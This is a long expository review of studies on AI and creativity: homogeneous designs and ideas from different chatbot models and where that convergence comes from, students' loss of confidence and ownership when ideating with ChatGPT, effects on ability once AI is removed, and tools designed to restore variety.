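Designers might avoid producing similar work by using chatbots from different companies instead of all using the same one, but only if those chatbots produce different designs. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues tested this in *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) by giving 15 leading AI models the same briefs for screen designs.

Fifteen models each designed a web page for the same 160 briefs, producing 2,400 designs. Human designers worked from the same briefs. There were two briefs for each of 80 tasks, with the same goal and type of page but different industries. One brief, for example, asked for a mortgage application form for a brand called Hearthline and supplied the borrower's name, income and purchase price. The briefs left the layout and visual style open.

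### Measuring how alike two screens are

The researchers wrote software that divides each page into sections, such as a navigation bar or a table, and matches them with similar sections of another page. They trained it so that new wording, icons or spacing would barely change the similarity score, while a new arrangement would change it a lot. Layout makes up 90% of the score and colours 10%. Distinctiveness is 1 minus similarity, so 0 means two pages have the same design and 1 means they have nothing in common.

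Suppose two screens for the ticket machine each have a header that counts for 20% of the page and a payment panel that counts for 30%. The other half is a list of stations on one screen and a map on the other, so those parts don't match. If the headers have a similarity of 0.9 and the payment panels 0.8, the layout similarity is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. If the colours have a similarity of 0.8, the overall similarity is 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.46, and the distinctiveness is 0.54.

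To check the score, the researchers showed three reviewers two pairs of designs at a time and asked which pair was more alike. In the 80 cases where the reviewers' combined verdict was clear, the score agreed with it 82.5% of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another about 85% of the time, so the score did almost as well as another reviewer would.

The benchmark has three measures. Originality is how much designs by different companies' models differ, on average, for the same brief. Creative range is how much one model's two designs for a pair of briefs differ, on average. Appropriateness is the share of a brief's requirements that a design meets, such as showing the right purchase price or having a button to continue.

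| Measure | Average of 15 models | Best model | Human designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.646 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.764 |
| Creative range | 0.581 | 0.634 (GLM-5.3) | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness | 97.2% | 99.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 98.0% |

Every model met more than 90% of the requirements, so the designs were usually adequate. But the models' designs were more like one another than like the human designs, and they changed much less when the industry changed.

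A model can have a distinctive style and still produce similar designs for different briefs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first for originality and last for creative range, at 0.472. Its screens may look unlike those from other chatbots, but a clinic and a shop that both use it may get similar ones.

### What the human scores compare

The human score for originality compares people's designs with the models' designs. It shows that the two differed, but does not show whether people who worked from the same brief differed from one another.

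The human score of 0.902 for creative range probably overstates people's advantage over the models. The human designers could browse public galleries such as Behance and adapt designs they found there, while the models received only the brief. Several designers took part, so the two designs in a human pair may have come from different people, whereas both designs in a model's pair came from the same model. These differences may partly explain why the human pairs varied even more than a model's designs for two unrelated tasks, which scored 0.811. Still, designers normally look at other people's work, so the comparison is realistic in that respect.

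High distinctiveness is not always good. Seed 1.6 Flash, one of 18 other models the researchers scored, reached 0.810 for originality, above the human designs. But it met only 73.7% of the requirements, so its pages may have been unusual partly because parts were missing or wrong. The human designs were both distinctive and appropriate, a combination none of the 33 models matched.

All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They tested only the models' default output, giving one plain request per design and no instruction to be original.

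### Chatbots and people on word tests

The same pattern appears in verbal tasks. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared 22 chatbot models with 102 people on three tests. One was the Alternative Uses Test. Another, which Doshi and Hauser also used, was to name ten unrelated words. The third was to write a chain of words, each suggested by the one before it.

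The main comparison in an earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), used seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models would not exaggerate the similarity. The researchers turned each set of answers into an embedding and calculated the average distance between sets, where 0 means the same meaning.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
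|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chains of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the word chains. A clear difference between models and people appeared only when the researchers compared the answers with one another.

To check whether the models' shared phrasing explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison with only single-word uses. The gap was smaller but still large, with 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people.

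On the uses test, five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another about as much as models from different companies did, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones do not seem to be more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between lists of uses from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For answers to 100 open-ended questions from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study did not control for answer length, and Wenger and Kenett had found that longer answers score as slightly more alike. If newer models write more, that could explain part of the fall.

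### Why different companies' models converge

Chatbot models could become alike in either of two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The company then tunes it, first on examples of requests with good answers, and later by rewarding the answers that people or scoring software prefer.

Wenger suspects that the models produce similar work because they learn from similar text. Most models are trained on text collected from the internet, "which functionally means they're all trained on roughly the same data," she says in Dolan (2026), *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also points to shared collections such as those derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wenger and Kenett could not test this explanation in their experiment because they compared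 only finished chatbots.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked at the stages of training separately. They asked three pretrained models that had not been tuned to complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt, as a chatbot might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The other two models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, mostly compared time to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

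So models from different developers already favoured some of the same answers before tuning. This supports the explanation that the similarity comes from pretraining, though the researchers did not examine the training texts. In a preliminary check, the frequency of a metaphor in those texts did not by itself predict which metaphor a model would favour.

Tuning also affects how similar models' answers are. Fortier and colleagues asked four models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, after each stage of tuning. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which the models learned from example answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, increased the similarity only a little. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, also reports that learning from example answers is the stage that moves models furthest towards the common answer.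 When the models had to choose a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak".

These results suggest that most of the convergence happens before companies reward chatbots for answers that people approve of, the step usually suspected of making them bland.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to change which metaphors a model favours. They tuned Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples, including one new metaphor for each of five topics. When the new metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, such as time as a river, the model then used it in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the new metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still favoured the river. The researchers conclude that tuning can strengthen a preference but not introduce one. However, the model did adopt the sandwich metaphor after they repeated it five to seven times. Companies tune on far more examples, so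 they could probably introduce some preferences this way.

All of this evidence concerns text. Language models wrote the code for the screen designs, so the designs probably became alike for similar reasons, but nobody has traced their similarity back through training.

### Asking for something different

The simplest remedy is to ask for originality. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and imaginative and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between the models' lists of uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. The distance also rose, to 0.492, when they told the models to be bland and unoriginal, so some of the gain may come from any change in the instructions. They also raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random. According to Dolan, the answers became more varied but soon turned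 into gibberish.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had more success with newer models. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each generate sets of 150 stories, slogans or uses for objects. Asking for a response that would stand out from others the model might give to the same request raised the average distance within a set by 0.04 to 0.06. When the model also planned five broad directions first and then wrote 30 responses in each, the distance rose by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model, and automatic quality scores did not fall.

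For the ticket machine, a designer could ask a chatbot for five different approaches, such as human help, simpler screens or buying in advance, and then for several ideas within each. That should give the designer a wider choice, but the designer's colleagues might still get the same five approaches. Ibrahim and colleagues measured variety only within each model's own answers.

The evidence on using several models is mixed. Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies were almost as alike as the Llama models, but in the research on student product ideas, ideas combined from several companies' models were about as diverse as the students' own. Wenger and Kenett compared whole lists of uses and the other team compared single product ideas, which may explain some of the difference. Rusia and colleagues tested no remedies, so it is unknown whether any of them would work on screens.

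### What designers do with the output

Nobody chose among the 2,400 designs or improved them. A working designer might reject the first screen, add an idea from user research and change the layout. The benchmark therefore measures the material designers start from rather than their finished work.

In the pooled studies of people's own work, AI increased similarity by only about a third of a standard deviation, while the gap between models and people on Wenger and Kenett's uses test was 2.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scales differ, but it fits the idea that people restore much of the variety that the models lack.

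Jackson, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design*, traced where the ideas in finished designs came from. Eighteen pairs of software professionals had 90 minutes to plan an app that helps students find secure bicycle parking. They received a list of required features and could consult ChatGPT, which 16 pairs did. The researchers told them that designs would be judged on completeness and did not ask them to be creative.

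Two researchers then looked for features that were new, surprising and valuable compared with the list of requirements. They found 29, in 13 of the 18 designs. They used recordings and chat logs to attribute 15 to the people alone, nine to ChatGPT and five to both. One pair thought of screening uploaded pictures for lewd images because a similar system existed at work. Another imagined using the app and decided that the home screen should show where the bicycle was.

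The people also redefined the problem, for example by deciding what to leave out or checking how Google Maps handled a similar one. ChatGPT proposed solutions, but it never changed how a pair understood the problem during a session.

Jackson and colleagues describe ChatGPT's ideas as relatively homogeneous and mostly standard features, such as moderating reviews. Three of its nine contributions were the same idea, tracking how many parking spaces were free. But people repeated ideas at about the same rate. By the researchers' list, the 15 human contributions contain 12 different ideas and ChatGPT's nine contain seven. There is better evidence that ChatGPT's ideas were ordinary than that they were unusually alike.

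How the pairs used ChatGPT may have mattered. Of the 16 pairs that used it, five produced no creative features, and four of those five had pasted in many of the requirements and had ChatGPT write some or all of the design. The pair that got the most ideas from ChatGPT, four of the nine, began with an open request that left out the requirements. These numbers are too small to prove a pattern. A current model might also contribute more, because the sessions took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than the models in the benchmark.

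People with less experience may change less of what AI gives them. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, warn that people who make websites by describing what they want and letting AI write the code may unintentionally make websites less varied. They suggest that tools should include some deliberate friction to encourage people to question the defaults. The tools' own explanations might discourage such questioning. *Design Theater* (2026) reports that AI interface tools produce similar colours and layouts while describing them as choices tailored to the user, but it does not test whether people believe those descriptions.

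## Design students using ChatGPT: equal ideas, lower confidence

If inexperienced people change little of what AI gives them, that may affect both their designs and how they see their own abilities. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) studied whether using ChatGPT for ideation in a university course affects students' creative confidence, their belief that they can produce creative ideas.

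### Three concepts alone, then three with ChatGPT

The participants were second-year students of user experience design, which shapes how people use a product or service. Each developed six concepts for a shared space. One brief asked for a meeting place where government, developers and citizens could work together. Over two weeks of homework, the students wrote three concepts without generative AI and then three with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

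Of the 96 students on the course, 63 agreed to take part, but only 35 handed in everything the researchers needed. These 35 may have been more motivated than the rest. They produced 214 concepts, half of them with ChatGPT.

Two designers with more than five years' experience rated every concept from 1 to 5 on originality, clarity, whether it addressed the problem, and whether it could solve it. They didn't know whether the student had used ChatGPT, and they judged the written descriptions rather than the pictures, which varied widely in polish. After each half, the students filled in a questionnaire, rating their agreement with statements about their ideas and the process.

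### What the experts saw

The median score was 3.25 for concepts made without ChatGPT and 3.37 for those made with it. If ChatGPT had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise about 78% of the time (p = 0.779). The study began as Krajcer's 2024 master's thesis, *ChatGPT and ideation*, which also compares the concepts in pairs, matching each unaided concept with an AI-assisted one. The unaided concept scored higher in 50 pairs, the AI-assisted one in 50, and seven pairs tied.

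This doesn't prove that the ideas were equally good. With 35 students, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, measured on the differences between each student's two scores. It could easily have missed a smaller gain or loss. The thesis also shows that each expert's scores were fairly consistent across the criteria, but the two experts may still have disagreed with each other. If they often did, a real difference would be harder to detect.

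The thesis also compared scores for each of the six briefs. ChatGPT concepts scored higher on one brief, and students' average scores were lower with ChatGPT on another. Two results among a dozen comparisons could be chance, especially as they point in opposite directions.

### What the students felt

The students' own ratings were less even. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and the researchers' p-values, corrected for multiple tests.

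| Statement, shortened | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident I came up with creative ideas | 4 | 3 | 0.042 |
| I feel confident with my design choices | 4 | 3 | 0.036 |
| The process stimulated creative thinking | 4 | 3 | 0.003 |
| I felt in the flow | 4 | 3 | 0.004 |
| My energy level was high | 3 | 2 | 0.006 |
| I felt engaged | 3 | 3 | 0.025 |
| The concepts were useful | 4 | 3 | 0.012 |
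| The concepts were novel | 3 | 3 | 0.309 (could be chance) |
| My knowledge of the problem increased | 3 | 3 | 0.116 (could be chance) |

The researchers corrected the p-values because running many tests makes chance results more likely, a risk that also affects Fu and colleagues' experiment. They used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts a group's p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not below the usual threshold of 0.05. Knowledge of the problem was measured by one of four tests about how the students thought. Its p-value of 0.029 would have been significant alone, but 0.029 × 4 = 0.116, so the apparent loss of understanding was not statistically significant after correction.

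Krajcer and colleagues divided their 16 tests into five groups, and some of the results depend on that choice. If all 16 formed one group, the results for stimulation, flow, energy and usefulness would still be statistically significant, but those for confidence and engagement would not. The evidence that students had a worse experience with ChatGPT is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lost confidence.

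The fall in confidence was also not widespread. About 21 of the 35 students appear to have given the same answer to the statement about creative ideas after both halves of the study, since the published effect size fits only if the researchers calculated it from the other 14 or so.

### Answers too finished to build on

Sixteen students said they felt less ownership of their ideas or less pride in them. One felt as if a teammate had come up with the idea and left the student to develop it. The same student complained that ChatGPT gave very detailed answers even when asked not to finish the idea. Another found it hard to be creative because "it already does everything for me". The car designers whose complaints led to Inkspire had said similar things about generated pictures.

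The students' requests were part of the problem. Thirty students asked for a detailed concept, mostly by entering their design question or the brief. Three asked ChatGPT to carry out a brainstorming method for them rather than help them do it themselves. Students also sketched and drew mind maps less than in the first half, and eight copied ideas with little change. In interviews, three students struggled to explain important parts of concepts they had submitted.

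These comments are hard to weigh because the researchers asked open questions only after the ChatGPT half of the study, including one about how ChatGPT had harmed the creative process. They did not ask students a similar question about working without it.

When asked whether they would recommend ChatGPT for ideation, the students gave a median answer of 4 out of 5, and only three disagreed. They praised its speed, its reminders of features they might have forgotten, and its clear wording. Students can be glad of the help and still feel that the result isn't quite theirs.

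A student who pasted in ChatGPT's idea could truthfully disagree with the main confidence statement, "I am confident I came up with creative ideas", without doubting their own ability. Before the experiment, students had instead rated whether they *could* come up with a creative solution, so the later drop may partly reflect who deserved credit for the ideas. Five students did say they had begun to doubt their own skills, particularly in writing. Because the questionnaire used only one statement for most of these feelings, it cannot separate self-doubt from students giving ChatGPT the credit.

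### Was it the second half of the homework?

The researchers had every student use ChatGPT second so that its ideas could not influence the unaided concepts. But by the fourth concept, students may have used up their best ideas or grown bored with the brief, which would lower energy, flow and stimulation whatever tool they used. If students were running out of ideas, ChatGPT may also have offset a decline in the experts' ratings, in which case the equal scores would hide a benefit.

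An earlier pilot, *Exploring ChatGPT's impact on student team ideation outcomes for new product development*, avoided this problem by giving ChatGPT to only one of two groups of students. The ChatGPT group reported less enjoyment and empowerment. It also produced about half as many original ideas on average, a worse result than Krajcer and colleagues found. But most of these students were engineers working in teams, and the ChatGPT group had extra training in the software, so the groups differed in more than their access to AI.

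Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans who regularly used AI to recall, in random order, one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They found no sign that the order mattered. People rated the AI-assisted work as less creative (4.5 against 5.4 out of 7) and said they had felt less authentic while making it (5.0 against 6.1). The results were similar among 250 people in the United Kingdom.

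Carson and colleagues tested whether people in the British group valued work less because it took less effort. Effort explained only a small part of the gap in authenticity, while the feeling that the work contained less of the maker's love explained about three times as much. However, nobody assigned people to use AI on a particular work. They may have used it for things they already cared less about, in which case low attachment would be a reason for using AI as well as a result.

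In Fu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants' belief in their own ability did not differ significantly between the two sessions. These participants made one or two advertisements on the spot, while the design students had to present ChatGPT's concepts as coursework.

### The architecture study

Another way to deal with tiredness is to have everyone work unaided first, then give half of them AI and the other half a different tool. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* with 36 students, most of whom were not training as architects. Each spent 30 minutes sketching the overall form of a research laboratory and 30 minutes revising it. For the revision, 18 generated pictures with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and 18 searched ArchDaily, a website of real buildings. Both groups revised second, so tiredness should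 have affected them about equally.

The researchers compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Eight judges rated the drawings from 1 to 5:

- With AI, the average went from 2.819 to 2.903, a rise of 0.084.
- With ArchDaily, it went from 2.921 to 2.785, a fall of 0.136.
- The estimated advantage of AI is 0.084 − (−0.136) = 0.220 points.

Dividing 0.220 by the standard deviation of the first drawings' scores, about 0.38, gives 0.583 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.476 to 1.643 standard deviations, or from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.6. This range is compatible with AI having harmed the drawings, had no effect or helped a great deal.

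The ratings were also unreliable. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the judges was 0.157 for the first drawings and 0.208 for the revised ones. The judges scored clarity, detail and visual communication rather than originality, so even reliable ratings would not have shown whether AI improved the ideas.

Xiao and colleagues measured creative self-belief in two ways, with two statements about the task and three general ones, such as "I have a good imagination." Students cannot easily read the general statements as being about ChatGPT's share of the work, so these statements avoid the problem with Krajcer and colleagues' wording.

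General self-belief fell from 3.80 to 3.57 in the AI group and rose from 3.54 to 3.74 in the ArchDaily group. The difference between these changes was −0.543 standard deviations (interval −1.068 to −0.017). The rise in the ArchDaily group accounts for almost half of this difference, though Xiao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the fall in the AI group. Looking at real buildings may have encouraged the ArchDaily students. The AI group also started higher, and by the end the two groups did not differ significantly.

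The interval only just excludes zero, and general self-belief was one of four outcomes. A Holm–Bonferroni correction across the four would probably have made this result non-significant, as it did for the result on problem understanding in the other study. Confidence about the task showed a similar relative decline (−0.48), but that could be chance.

The student and architecture studies each give only weak evidence that confidence falls, but both found a drop, and their weaknesses differ. The student study's fixed order cannot explain the architecture result, and the architecture study's use of ArchDaily as the comparison cannot explain the student result. A modest short-term fall in confidence therefore seems more likely than not, but neither study followed students long enough to show whether it lasts.

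### Who leads the work

Design students who choose how to use AI do not always report a loss of ownership or creativity. In *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students*, 31% of respondents agreed that they had less ownership of their projects since they started using AI, and 44% disagreed. Similarly, 31% agreed that they had become less creative, and 40% disagreed. According to the paper's abstract, AI use does not affect these perceptions, which is too strong when almost a third of students report a loss.

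About 71% felt they kept ownership when they used AI only to check for anything they had missed, compared with 56% when they used it to get started and 50% when they used it for tasks they didn't know how to do. Most also edited its output. The students in Krajcer and colleagues' study had to use ChatGPT to generate ideas, the part of a project that many designers most want to call their own.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. People felt the work was theirs when they had led it, repeatedly revised it or rewritten it, but not when they had only approved AI's suggestions. One participant said of a task that did not feel like their own, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

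Respondents could feel that work was theirs even if they could not have done it alone. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the one they disowned. Two respondents who had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw used AI to help produce the illustrations they had imagined. People did disown work they could not understand, which fits the design students who could not explain their concepts. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks.

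Experiments on writing give some support to the idea that how people use AI matters. Penn State describes one in which 269 people did writing tasks based on their jobs. Some worked without AI, some wrote a draft and used AI to refine it, and some copied and pasted AI's text. Copying reduced people's confidence in their ability and their sense that the work was theirs.

Software can also make copying harder. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that several chatbot interfaces with friction, meaning features that slow or limit copying answers, gave people more ownership of their writing than ordinary ChatGPT did. Ownership was highest when people wrote by themselves.

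Krajcer and colleagues similarly suggest that design students could ask ChatGPT for distant associations and combine them themselves, instead of asking for a finished concept. For the ticket machine, a student might ask how lighthouses, libraries and vending machines help strangers, then work out alone what a frightened passenger could use. The researchers have not tested whether this approach protects confidence. They also warn of a possible cycle in which students who feel less creative rely on AI more and then feel even less creative. Their two-week study could not test for this cycle, and it measured how students felt rather than what they could do without ChatGPT.

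## What remains when the AI is taken away

Over-reliance on AI means accepting its output or depending on it so much that the work or the person's own ability suffers. Heavy use alone is not over-reliance. A designer who has software line up the buttons on the ticket machine's screen has usefully delegated a chore if they could still spot a crooked button and move it by hand. But designers rely on AI too much when they let a chatbot decide what troubles older passengers and cannot tell when it has guessed wrong. Both may do good work on an ordinary day, and the difference appears when the tool makes a mistake or isn't available.

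To find out what people can still do without AI, researchers let them practise with it and then test them alone.

### Practising with answers or with hints

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, both run online, one on divergent thinking with 460 people and one on convergent thinking with 640. The researchers randomly assigned people to do three practice rounds with no help, with ready-made solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, or with guidance from it. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute as a distraction before doing the same kind of task alone.

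The divergent task was the Alternative Uses Test, in which participants had two minutes to list uses for each object, such as a tyre or a shoe. During practice, the solutions group saw seven uses that GPT-4o had suggested. The guidance group saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as substituting a part or combining the object with something else. Software trained on human judgements rated the originality of all 9,457 ideas from 1 to 5.

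The convergent task was the Remote Associates Test, in which people have a minute to find a word that links three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". During practice, the solutions group saw GPT-4o's answer to each puzzle, and the guidance group saw words the model associated with each clue. In the test, everyone tried two new puzzles alone.

Seeing the answers helped people solve more puzzles during practice. In the uses task, neither kind of help made people's ideas more original, even while it was available. GPT-4o's own suggestions averaged 3.25 for originality, almost half a point higher than the ideas of the people who saw them, so it seems that many people preferred their own ideas. Kumar and colleagues describe short-term boosts to creativity in general, but their results show a clear boost only for the puzzles.

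The table compares how people did in the test with how the group that had practised without help did.

| Test without AI | After practice with solutions | After practice with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of uses | No clear difference | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Number of uses | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Variety within each person's list | No clear difference | Lower (p = 0.017) |
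| Word puzzles solved | No clear difference | 10.6 percentage points lower (p = 0.005) |

The guidance was meant to work like a coach, but the people who had it did worst. Their loss on the puzzles was plausibly between 2.7 and 18.6 points, though that range should probably be wider because the researchers appear, from the statistics, to have treated each person's two answers as independent. The experiments show neither lasting benefit nor harm for people who had seen solutions.

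### Why the help did not carry over

Someone who has read that "book" links the three clues in one word puzzle still has to search from scratch when the next puzzle gives three new words. The AI's answers raised the practice scores without teaching people how to search.

With guidance, GPT-4o supplied the associations and people only had to find the link between them. In the test they had to think of the associations too, which they had practised less than the people who worked alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest this as one reason the guidance group found the test harder. But the guidance was much longer than a one-word answer, and people had to read it under time pressure. They may have been more tired by the time of the test, and the experiment can't separate that effect from dependence on the AI.

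People may also pay less attention to ideas that don't feel like theirs. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites the experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, in which people gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for ideas they produced with ChatGPT and 64% for ideas they produced without it. The paper argues that people who feel less responsible have less reason to think about what they could learn from the task.

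The strategies seem to have kept affecting people's ideas after the strategies were taken away. People given strategies listed uses that were more alike than those listed by people without help, both during practice and when they later worked alone. For example, someone who adopted the strategy of turning objects into containers might make flowerpots out of a shoe and a tyre in practice, then out of a bottle in the test. The guidance group's test ideas also tended to resemble their own practice ideas more than other people's did, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

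Kumar and colleagues describe this as lasting homogenisation, but their firm result concerns the variety within each person's list. They also compared ideas sampled from different people and report that the guidance group's ideas were more alike in the test. They give no significance test for that result, and the groups had not differed on this measure during practice.

AI coaching is not always harmful. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) cites a study in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version set up as a tutor did less harm. A tutor can respond to a student's mistakes, whereas Kumar and colleagues gave their participants a fixed list they could not ask about.

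The same paper reports its own experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI improved performance at first. People who lost access to it after 10 to 15 minutes then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Giving up early would matter in design because the first idea is often an obvious one. But arithmetic and comprehension questions have right answers, so the results may not apply to searching for many different ideas.

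These results are less favorable to AI than those of Fu and colleagues, whose tests after the advertisement task found no overall change in either kind of thinking. Participants in that study had made something of their own with ChatGPT, which may keep people more involved than reading answers does.

### A week with ChatGPT, and a month later

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) brought 61 university students into a laboratory every day for a week. Each day the students had three minutes to list uses for an object, then unlimited time to solve a product problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual reality glasses. A randomly chosen half used ChatGPT on every day except the first and last, when nobody had AI. After a month, the researchers asked everyone to list uses for a sponge, again without AI.

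Two raters who did not know which students had used ChatGPT scored the novelty of each student's proposed uses for the objects, and each student's score was the total. Software scored how similar the proposed uses were in meaning. The objects changed from day to day, so scores are comparable only within the same day.

| Day | Did half the students have ChatGPT? | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Novelty, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group |
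|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Yes | 39.8 | 14.8 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 7 | No | 17.6 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 | No | Figures conflict | Figures conflict | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Students using ChatGPT scored far higher for novelty than students without it, but most of that advantage disappeared the day they lost access. The gap that remained on day 7 could be due to chance (p = 0.053). The published figures for day 30 are inconsistent. One set shows almost no difference in novelty and the other shows a significant advantage for the students who had used ChatGPT, but neither shows those students doing worse.

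Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". But in their data, people who stopped using it only returned to about the level of those who had never used it. On the product problem, the former users' ideas scored slightly higher for usefulness on day 7. Five days of use did not teach students to be more creative, but it did not make them measurably less creative either.

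The result on similarity is more worrying. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than the control group's. But the gap was smaller the day after they stopped using ChatGPT (0.03) than three weeks later (0.06), which is odd if it was an after-effect. The day-30 result also depends on one object. Each student's answers are compared with many other people's, and the paper describes no adjustment for this, so the difference may be less certain than its p-value suggests.

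De Rooij and Biskjaer also found tentative signs of carry-over in their pooled studies. In an interview with Dolan, they compare homogenisation to design fixation.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* describes a longer study with a worse result for ability, in which Kosmyna, Tarpin-Bernard and Rivet followed people who wrote essays over four months. Those who had relied on AI remembered less and could not match the control group once AI was removed. The difference may be due to the duration, since four months allow more time for dependence than five days, or to the task, since writing an essay takes more sustained work than listing uses for a sponge.

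None of the studies lasting days or months tested working designers. The similarity result would matter most to a design team, since colleagues who had all used the same chatbot might keep proposing similar ideas for a ticket machine, say, in a meeting without it.

### Programmers who kept the ideas for themselves

People can also leave the thinking to AI while they are still using it. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) observed this in 20 student programmers. Each student did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running on GPT-4.1, and half started with Copilot. Some tasks required an efficient algorithm, and others required the design of an application, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts. The students thought aloud while the researchers recorded what each student was doing at each moment.

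Two tasks took the students an average of 35 minutes alone and 28 minutes with Copilot, but they generated ideas less often and for less time with Copilot. One student said, "Having access to LLM made me lazy." The students also had fewer moments of insight with Copilot, which the researchers counted only if both they and the student agreed that one had happened.

The work was better with Copilot, however. Experts judged 32 of the 40 assisted solutions correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. This may partly explain the fall in insights, since a student who never gets stuck has fewer chances for a breakthrough. Having fewer insights is therefore not proof of worse thinking, though it could matter if the student later needs a skill that the struggle would have built, which nobody tested.

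Assisted solutions to the algorithm tasks were also more alike, with an average distance in meaning 45% smaller even after the researchers left out incorrect answers. This comparison used only two of the four algorithm questions, because the others had too few solutions in one condition. The application tasks, which are closer to a design brief, showed no reliable difference, so the study is weak evidence that AI narrows design work.

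How students divided the work with Copilot seemed to affect how many moments of insight they had. Eight mostly thought up the solution themselves and had Copilot write the code. They had 49 moments of insight, or about six each. Five relied on Copilot at every stage and had seven in total. Three let it produce the ideas and the code but checked the result closely, and they had four in total. The remaining four wrote their own solutions and used Copilot to check them.

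Students who came up with the ideas themselves and delegated the coding to Copilot also had the most varied solutions. Their ratio of unique ideas was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for those who used Copilot throughout and 0.42 for those who let it produce the ideas. The difference between the first two groups is small, and the students chose how to work. Some used Copilot for everything because they found a task hard, so weaker students may have delegated more. Saghi and colleagues call the benefit of coming up with one's own ideas a hypothesis for future experiments.

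For design, the hypothesis is nearly the opposite of Hou and colleagues' advice to use AI mainly for ideation, which was based on ratings of the posters. A company that only wants a good poster this week might follow that advice, but a designer who wants to stay good at finding ideas might prefer to find them without AI and use it to draw them.

### FlexMind: asking what is wrong with an idea

Designers who use AI for ideas could choose a tool that makes them work on those ideas. *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around drawbacks and remedies. A designer enters a brief, such as cleaning laundry with less water, and the software lists 50 ideas in ten categories. If the designer picks a lemon spray, one button brings up three drawbacks, such as dirt left in the fabric. Another brings up three remedies for that drawback, such as loosening the dirt with ultrasound.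 The designer can then ask for the drawbacks of each remedy.

The ideas stay on the screen as a branching tree, so designers can leave one branch and return to it later. They can also add their own drawbacks and remedies anywhere. The aim is to keep them from accepting the first plausible answer, as people easily do in a chat.

Twenty design and engineering professionals each spent 30 minutes on one problem with FlexMind and 30 minutes on another with ChatGPT, in varied order. Both tools used the same model. Four senior specialists, two for each problem, rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility and value without knowing which tool had been used. The average rating was 3.18 out of 5 with FlexMind and 2.59 with ChatGPT. Seventeen of the 20 professionals did better with FlexMind.

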